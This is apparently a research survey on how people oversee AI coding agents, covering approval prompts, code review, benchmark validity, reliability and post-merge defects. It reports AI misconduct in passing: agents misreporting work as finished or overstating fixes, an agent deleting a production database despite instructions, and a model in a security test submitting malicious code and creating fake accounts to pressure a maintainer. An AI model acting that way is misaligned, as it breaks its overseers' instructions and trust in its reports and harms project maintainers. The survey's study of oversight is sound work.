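People catch more harmful requests when they expect trouble and when the approval prompt gives them more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 agent requests, half of them harmful. Some harmful requests looked fine in isolation. In one, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

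The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
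| The same facts, arranged around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the requests were different. The volunteers also only had to judge requests, and half of them were harmful, so they had much more reason to look closely than a developer who sees one harmful command in several hundred.

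Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them around the consequence cut harmful approvals by a further 8 points, but with 20 people per version, that difference could be chance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. At 100 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds each adds up to about 28 minutes, so detailed prompts are practical only if the tool requests approval for far fewer actions.

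### Code that looks right

Code reviewers have more to look at than people approving commands, but still miss many defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the task's automated checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

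One task was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the example from the task description or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

The researchers traced where each attempt at checking failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 of those, the extra effort was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the evidence in 30 cases and misread it in five. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 30, and fixed two other defects by different routes. The most common problem was therefore failing to think of the right test.

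Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python helped. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

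The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice may explain part of the increase. Still, few developers find out so quickly about the defects they let through, and in ordinary work a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

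*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that reviewers relax over time. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects during 2025. They approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

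Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, and note that reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The agents were improving throughout 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so their data fit a lapse in attention and a sensible response to better agents about equally well.

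### The work of supervising

The volume of code that agents produce makes review harder. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it, and half said they sometimes approve agent code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Most of these developers still found agents worthwhile, and 83% said agents had reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey as very or extremely demanding. The hardest were understanding code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files and sessions (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Their doubts have some basis, because 41% often saw agents report a task as finished when parts were missing or broken.

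Each kind of check may also leave developers less attention for the other. Developers who found it more tiring to handle approval requests and other interruptions were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't understand, though the link is weak and could run in either direction. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most teams would have no record of a harmful action that left no mark on the code.

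### Reviewing an analysis

Detection rates are also low for human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which researchers inserted errors into manuscripts and sent them to journal reviewers. On average, the reviewers found two of eight errors in the first trial, about a third of ten in the second, and 2.6 of nine in the third. In the second trial, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

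Errors in an analysis are easy to miss when the code runs and the result looks reasonable. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes nine results from business analytics agents that a human reviewer had passed and an automated check later flagged. Five were database queries with the wrong filter. In the other four, the agent misread a measure of forecast quality it had calculated, and reported systematically biased forecasts as well calibrated. These cases show that a second check can help, but not whether the human or the automated check was better overall, because they include only errors that the human missed.

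Agents' assumptions are another common problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use a web-browsing agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. The estimate was on the screen, in a long record of steps that participants found tedious to read.

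A second AI system can search such a record for the reviewer. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's research and asked people to review it. Some had only the paper and code, while others could also question an "audit agent" with access to the full record of the work. The second group's findings matched nine times as large a share of the planted errors. That is a large gain, but we can't tell from a ratio how many errors the second group still missed, and Queen and colleagues built the system they were testing.

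### Making work easier to check

A clearer display can make checking faster without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several ways of summarising an agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the requirements it had met and the assumptions it had made. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. These people found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

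The most serious failures may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts about agents to define 23 ways an agent can disappoint the person who delegated a task. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate failures in short scenarios by how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Users generally rated the more serious types of failure as harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work that the agent had not done. Excessive flattery was rated easy to notice and not very serious.

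These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. They may also have judged a failure to be serious partly because they imagined it going unnoticed. But relying on experience is also a problem, because people can report only the failures they noticed. Only 1 of 14 raters had known an agent to expose private information, while 15 of 17 had seen one give in to a user against the evidence. Hidden failures are probably more common than such figures suggest. People also forget failures. Before reading any scenarios, participants recalled examples of only 14 of the 23 types, although every type had happened to at least one of them.

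One remedy is to tell the agent in advance what evidence to provide. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary task descriptions with explicit contracts that stated the goal, which files the agent could change, which commands it could run, and what its report had to contain. Two models of different strength worked on ten small tasks, such as fixing a failing test or correcting a setup guide, in 64 runs. Three AI reviewers scored each result without being told which kind of instructions the agent had received.

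Reviewers rated the evidence better under the contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and worse in none. Agents given a contract listed the changed files with reasons in 93% of reports and stated known limitations in 80%, compared with 7% and 0% for agents given an ordinary description. No agent in these pairs described the remaining risks, but every agent wrote a section on them in four further runs where the contract required one. Runs with a contract used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) and took 38% more time.

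The pilot shows that agents supply this kind of evidence when asked and mostly leave it out otherwise. It can't show that contracts help anyone catch mistakes, because the code had none to catch. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent touched a file it shouldn't have. The reviewers were also AI models from the same family as the agents, and another model from that family ran the study and drafted the paper.

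A report is still only the agent's account of its work. One agent in the pilot, working from an ordinary description, wrote that it had repaired four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers didn't flag the discrepancy. Mittal and colleagues recommend that tools give users evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent says, such as screenshots or a short replay of what it did. After an agent changed more than it should have, one of their participants began reading the diff before every commit instead of trusting the agent's summary.

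## What a benchmark pass rate leaves out

A coding benchmark gives agents a fixed set of tasks and checks their work independently of what they report, usually by running automated tests on their code. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the code passes. The pass rate is a reasonable way to compare agents, but someone deciding how much to delegate also needs to know whether a maintainer would accept the code, whether the agent would succeed at the same task again, and how much damage its failures could do.

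### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem comes with tests and the human-written fix that the project merged. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a study of whether maintainers would merge code that passes these tests.

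METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 pull requests written by agents and 47 of the original human fixes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged them all. Reviewers disagree about style and standards, so even a flawless agent could not expect a 100% acceptance rate. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its work accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

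On average, the agents passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and the maintainers would have merged their code on about 21%. Adjusting for how strict the maintainers are with human work raises the second figure to just under a third, about 24 percentage points below the pass rate. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

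The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that passed the tests: it was poor in quality (verbose, for example, or ignoring the project's standards), it broke other parts of the software, or it didn't fix the problem. The mix of reasons changed from model to model. On many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 wrote code that worked but was poor in quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality. The reason for rejection matters for delegation because reviewers can see untidy code in the diff but often miss code that passes the tests without fixing the problem.

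The study probably understates what agents can do now. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Each agent also had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change and resubmit it, so METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on the agents' abilities. However, METR did favour the agents in one respect by telling the maintainers not to penalise them for leaving out tests of their own.

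### Newer models and stricter standards

Cognition has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. Its instructions leave some requirements unstated, and the agent has to infer them from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in a related place, a thorough agent will fix it in both places. At the online shop, an agent that fixed the monthly sales page but left the same date error on the weekly page could fail such a requirement.

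A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score across all criteria. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The same score can correspond to different merge rates. A model could score 45% by producing 45 perfect solutions out of 100 and failing a blocking criterion on the rest, or by getting 60 solutions past the blocking criteria with an average of 75% on those. A maintainer would much prefer the 45 perfect solutions to 60 that each needed some repair.

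The choice of benchmark also affects how different the models look. The table combines scores from FrontierCode 2.0 with those in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
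| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 23.9% | 17.7% |

The three models score about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but GPT-6 Astra scores more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0. FrontierCode 2.0's stricter acceptance standards explain only part of this gap. Its tasks are also bigger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. The models' scores differ just as much on Terminal-Bench 4, although Cognition cites one of that benchmark's tasks as an example of instructions that leave nothing for the agent to infer.

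### Faulty tests

Pass rates also depend on whether the tests are correct. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified had design flaws and that models had seen some of its problems in training, so it encouraged developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

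Most of the flaws make good code fail. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, some instructions omit whole requirements, and some point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. Because the errors go in both directions, adding or subtracting a few points won't correct a score.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%. At least 10 of the 80 points would then come from broken tasks, where a pass might mean that the tests were weak, the model guessed an unstated requirement, or it had seen the answer before.

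In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the tests rarely rejected good code. When maintainers reviewed agents' code that had failed the tests, they found valid work on only 1 of 27 problems. Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real projects, but a user can't assume that their tests err in the same direction or equally often.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

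Another way to measure acceptance is to count the pull requests that real projects merge. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in fairly popular public GitHub projects. The projects merged 71% of them.

This average mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, and 83% of those were merged. The other four agents had a combined merge rate of 51%, with individual rates from 43% for Copilot to 65% for Cursor. Codex may have been better, but the way people use each tool could also matter. If users review an agent's work before opening a pull request, its worst attempts are never counted.

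Merge rates also varied by type of task, from 84% for documentation to 55% for performance improvements, with bug fixes at 64%. Pull requests that changed more code and more files were less likely to be merged.

Ehsani and colleagues then read 600 rejected pull requests, spread across the five agents, to find the main reason for each rejection.

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
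| No meaningful human review | 228 | 38% |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 142 | 24% |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 | 17% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other reasons, such as a wrong branch or a licence problem | 35 | 6% |
| No longer accessible | 38 | 6% |

Problems with the code account for only 133 of the 600 rejections, or 22%. Many of the others have more to do with how people organise their work. A duplicate, for example, may be good code that arrived after another fix, or one of several versions that the maintainer combined into a single change. Counting such a rejection as an agent error would make the agent look less capable than it is.

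But the other rejected pull requests weren't necessarily good. Nobody reviewed the largest group, and maintainers may have ignored some of them because they looked poor at a glance. Merging doesn't prove that a pull request is good either, since reviewers miss defects, some of which are found only after the merge.

The 71% merge rate is hard to compare with METR's results because people in real projects choose which tasks to give agents and can ask for revisions, both of which should raise the rate. A team deciding how much to delegate would learn more from its own merge rate for one agent and one type of task than from either figure, especially if it also recorded why it rejected the work it didn't merge.

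### Succeeding again on the same task

Suppose two agents each have an 80% pass rate on 100 tasks. A steady agent always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the consistency on that task is

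consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

| Share of runs that succeed (*p*) | 2*p* − 1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent's overall consistency is its average consistency across tasks. The steady agent scores 1, because its *p* is 0 or 1 on every task, and the erratic agent scores 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

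How much inconsistency matters depends on how the agent's work will be used. The next table compares an erratic agent and a steady one, each with a 90% pass rate. The erratic agent's runs are assumed to be independent, meaning one result doesn't affect the next.

| Chance of success on a randomly chosen task | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.999% | 90% |
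| Five successes in a row | 59% | 90% |

Two agents can have the same 90% pass rate if a steady one always fails the same tenth of the tasks and an erratic one has a 10% chance of failing any task. If the erratic agent prepares the same sales report every weekday and nobody checks it, it has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through a full week without an error. But if a quick test can recognise a correct result, the erratic agent is the better choice, because the user can run it again until the test passes. The steady agent's advantage is that a user can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves.

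Multiplying agents' success rates assumes that they fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against it when several agents use the same model, because such agents tend to fail together. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of tasks and a second agent misses 10% of mistakes. Multiplying gives an undetected error on 1% of tasks. But if both have the same blind spots, the second agent could miss every mistake the first one makes, leaving undetected errors on as many as 10% of tasks.

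### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

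The models were modestly consistent at best, and the newest were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Computation also varied widely between runs, which makes the cost of a task hard to predict.

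Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0 for consistency, but it would average about 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly.

The researchers measured robustness by making tools fail at random, changing the format of data, and rewording the instructions. They divided the new accuracy by the original and capped the score at 1, so an agent that fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes, but many had more trouble with rewording, even though the meaning stayed the same. A developer whose agent handles her requests well therefore can't assume it will do as well with a colleague's.

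Over 24 months of model releases, agents' accuracy improved much more than their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. The reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

These results may not carry over fully to coding. Neither benchmark involves work in a large codebase, and the researchers tried only one agent setup on each. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the best available. Consistency has to improve as accuracy approaches 100%, since an agent that succeeds 97% of the time on every task would score 0.88 for consistency. Better models could therefore solve much of the problem without work aimed at consistency.

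### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's best-known measure of agents, the time horizon, also depends heavily on how reliable the agent has to be. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both refer to the time a skilled person would need, and the agent usually spends much less time working.

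GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the task length by a factor of about 5.5. If the same curve holds for shorter tasks, a user who wanted 90% success would have to keep to tasks of about 9 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

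An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may also be much more reliable on some of them than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the ratio between them were still 5.5, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 would be a little over 2 hours, but this figure is also uncertain because it is calculated from the 12-hour estimate. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

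One reason is that METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had measured how long people take on 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable as evidence that agents are improving than any single horizon is as a guide to what to delegate today.

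A much longer time horizon also doesn't always mean that an AI can do much harder tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this range, so a small change in its success rate could change its horizon a lot.

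METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

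Company data show a similar difference between benchmarks and everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates for October of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

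In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the 80% horizon extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data. The comparison is rough, because METR did not measure that horizon directly and the two sets of tasks differ. A person may also step in to save time or change direction when the agent could have finished alone. Even so, a team that hands over a day and a half of its own work because of a 12-hour horizon would be relying on a number that doesn't describe that work.

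### Rare failures that do serious damage

Rabanser and colleagues cite several incidents, including one in 2025 in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In a pass rate, this deletion and a misspelled heading would each count as one failed task.

An agent with a higher pass rate can still create more repair work. Suppose one agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and each failure takes an hour to fix. Another fails on 50, of which 49 take an hour each and one destroys a database that takes 400 hours to rebuild. The second agent has the better pass rate, 95% against 90%, but its failures take 449 hours to fix instead of 100.

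Weighting failures by severity helps, but an average can still hide the worst ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

A violation is a breach of a rule, such as changing a booking without permission. Each violation has a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99 for safety, as does an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. The same score can therefore result from frequent minor violations or rare serious ones. For this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate warning.

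On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. An AI model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

Benchmarks are usually too small to reveal rare failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 1,000. A benchmark of 500 tasks would have a 61% chance of missing this, but a company that delegates 50 tasks a week would have a 93% chance of at least one disaster within a year. So a few hundred successful tasks provide good evidence about an agent's ordinary failures but little evidence about its worst ones.

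An agent can go far beyond its task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test with Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted. The test had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do anything similar.

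Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports seldom record how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. They recommend using the reports to learn about causes instead. The Replit case, for example, shows that telling an agent not to touch a database may not be enough to protect it. An agent without permission to delete the database can't do so, whatever its failure rate. Pan and colleagues therefore advise giving an agent instructions as careful as those for a junior employee, but no more access than an untrusted account would get.

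## What happens to agent code after it is merged

Because reviewers miss defects, researchers also follow code after it is merged, usually comparing agents' code with people's. They use four main measures, all imperfect.

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. It usually means that something went badly wrong, but a team that repairs faulty code instead of removing it will have few reverts. Follow-up fixes are changes that correct a merged one, and researchers have to work out from messages and shared files which change each fix corrected. Static-analysis tools check code without running it and flag likely bugs, security weaknesses and needless complexity, but many of the problems they flag never cause a failure. Line survival is how long an added line lasts before someone edits or deletes it. Developers edit lines to add features as well as to fix bugs, so a short life doesn't prove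 that a line was wrong.

Studies of line survival usually report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups of lines change. Suppose that in one week, among lines not yet changed, a project changes 10 of every 1,000 written by humans and 15 of every 1,000 written by agents. The hazard ratio for that week is 15/10, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means both kinds of line change at the same rate, and a ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer. Each line counts only for the time researchers could observe it, so they can include both year-old code and code merged last month.

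If the ratio stays constant over time, it also links the shares of lines that remain:

share of agents' lines untouched = (share of human lines untouched)^(hazard ratio)

If 70% of human lines are untouched after six months, a hazard ratio of 1.5 leaves 0.70^1.5, or about 59%, of agents' lines.

### Similar maintenance, more bug fixes

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed the lines added to 182 active open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, agents' lines changed at about the same rate as people's. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the data are consistent with a rate for agents anywhere from 15% lower to 45% higher.

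The hazard ratio is a better guide than the raw survival rates because it compares lines within the same project and adjusts for their age. In the raw counts, 76% of agents' lines survived to the end of the study, compared with 66% of human lines, but agents' lines were newer on average, and projects differ in how much they use agents and how often they change their code.

Agents' and humans' lines differed more in why they changed than in how often. Xia and Miller sorted later commits by purpose, using rules based on file types and commit messages, and an AI model for unclear cases. Corrective maintenance, which covers bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, was 46% more frequent for agents' lines (confidence interval 2% to 108%). After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents' lines changed less often for formatting, releases and build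 settings, which helps explain why the overall rates were so close.

Maintenance of agents' code varied enormously between projects, and review may be part of the reason. Across 177 projects, each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of pull requests merged without review went with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code, relative to human code in the same project. The data fit anything from almost no increase to about 12%. Maintenance includes every kind of change, so the figure does not measure a rise in bugs. The share of unreviewed merges includes pull requests written by people as well as agents. That share and five other project characteristics, such as the number of contributors, together explained only 6% of the variation in maintenance between projects.

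A 10-point higher agent share of a project's code also went with about 8% higher odds that a commit the next month was corrective. Xia and Miller adjusted for the project and the number of commits but not for the calendar month, so part of this link could come from agents' code and bug fixes both becoming more common over the year.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

Revert rates differ more between agents than between agents and people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were not clearly different from the human rate.

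Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for follow-up fixes to pull requests from the same five agents. They first identified later bug-fix pull requests that arrived within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. An AI model, which they had checked against human judgements, then decided whether each one corrected the original change. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 22.9% had a later bug fix in one of their files, but only 4.5% had one that the model judged to correct the original change.

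In the period covering both groups, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with a confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

The two studies put the agents in a very different order:

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
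|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex had the fewest reverts and the most fixes, while Devin had the most reverts and fewer fixes than Codex. This is possibly because a project can either revert or fix a faulty change, so a low rate of one can accompany a high rate of the other. The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 153 and 63 pull requests, and the two studies used different sets of projects.

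The revert rates are also rough estimates. Kraishan searched for revert messages among later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. In a file that changes often, a revert may have undone somebody else's change, which might be why even the human rate is above 11%.

That study measured churn, or later rework, as the number of follow-up commits per 100 lines changed. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code pull requests and 5.3 for human ones. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. Two or three follow-up commits to a pull request of median size would produce either figure, so the tenfold gap may come almost entirely from the difference in size.

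Agents write many of the fixes to their own code, but people make most of the later changes to it overall. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 70% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests and people opened 27%. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, counted every later commit that changed agents' lines, including those that added features, and found that people had made 88% of them.

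### Warnings in merged code

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran the static-analysis tool SonarQube on Python projects before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. About 16% of the fixes added at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 89% were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complex functions, which make code harder to maintain. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of them in its most severe category. Nearly half of the bugs were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program.

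A single pull request from Cursor accounted for 233 of the issues, or about a fifth. Once Cynthia and colleagues allowed for the number of lines changed, the agents no longer differed significantly. The study had no human-written fixes for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems.

Two studies compared the security of agents' and people's code, and their results point in opposite directions, though they did not measure quite the same thing. Xia and Miller used a dedicated security tool and found 14% more warnings per changed line in agents' code than in people's, and 51% more of the most severe kind. Kraishan searched for eight types of risky security pattern and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's.

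### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, and by the end of the period it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

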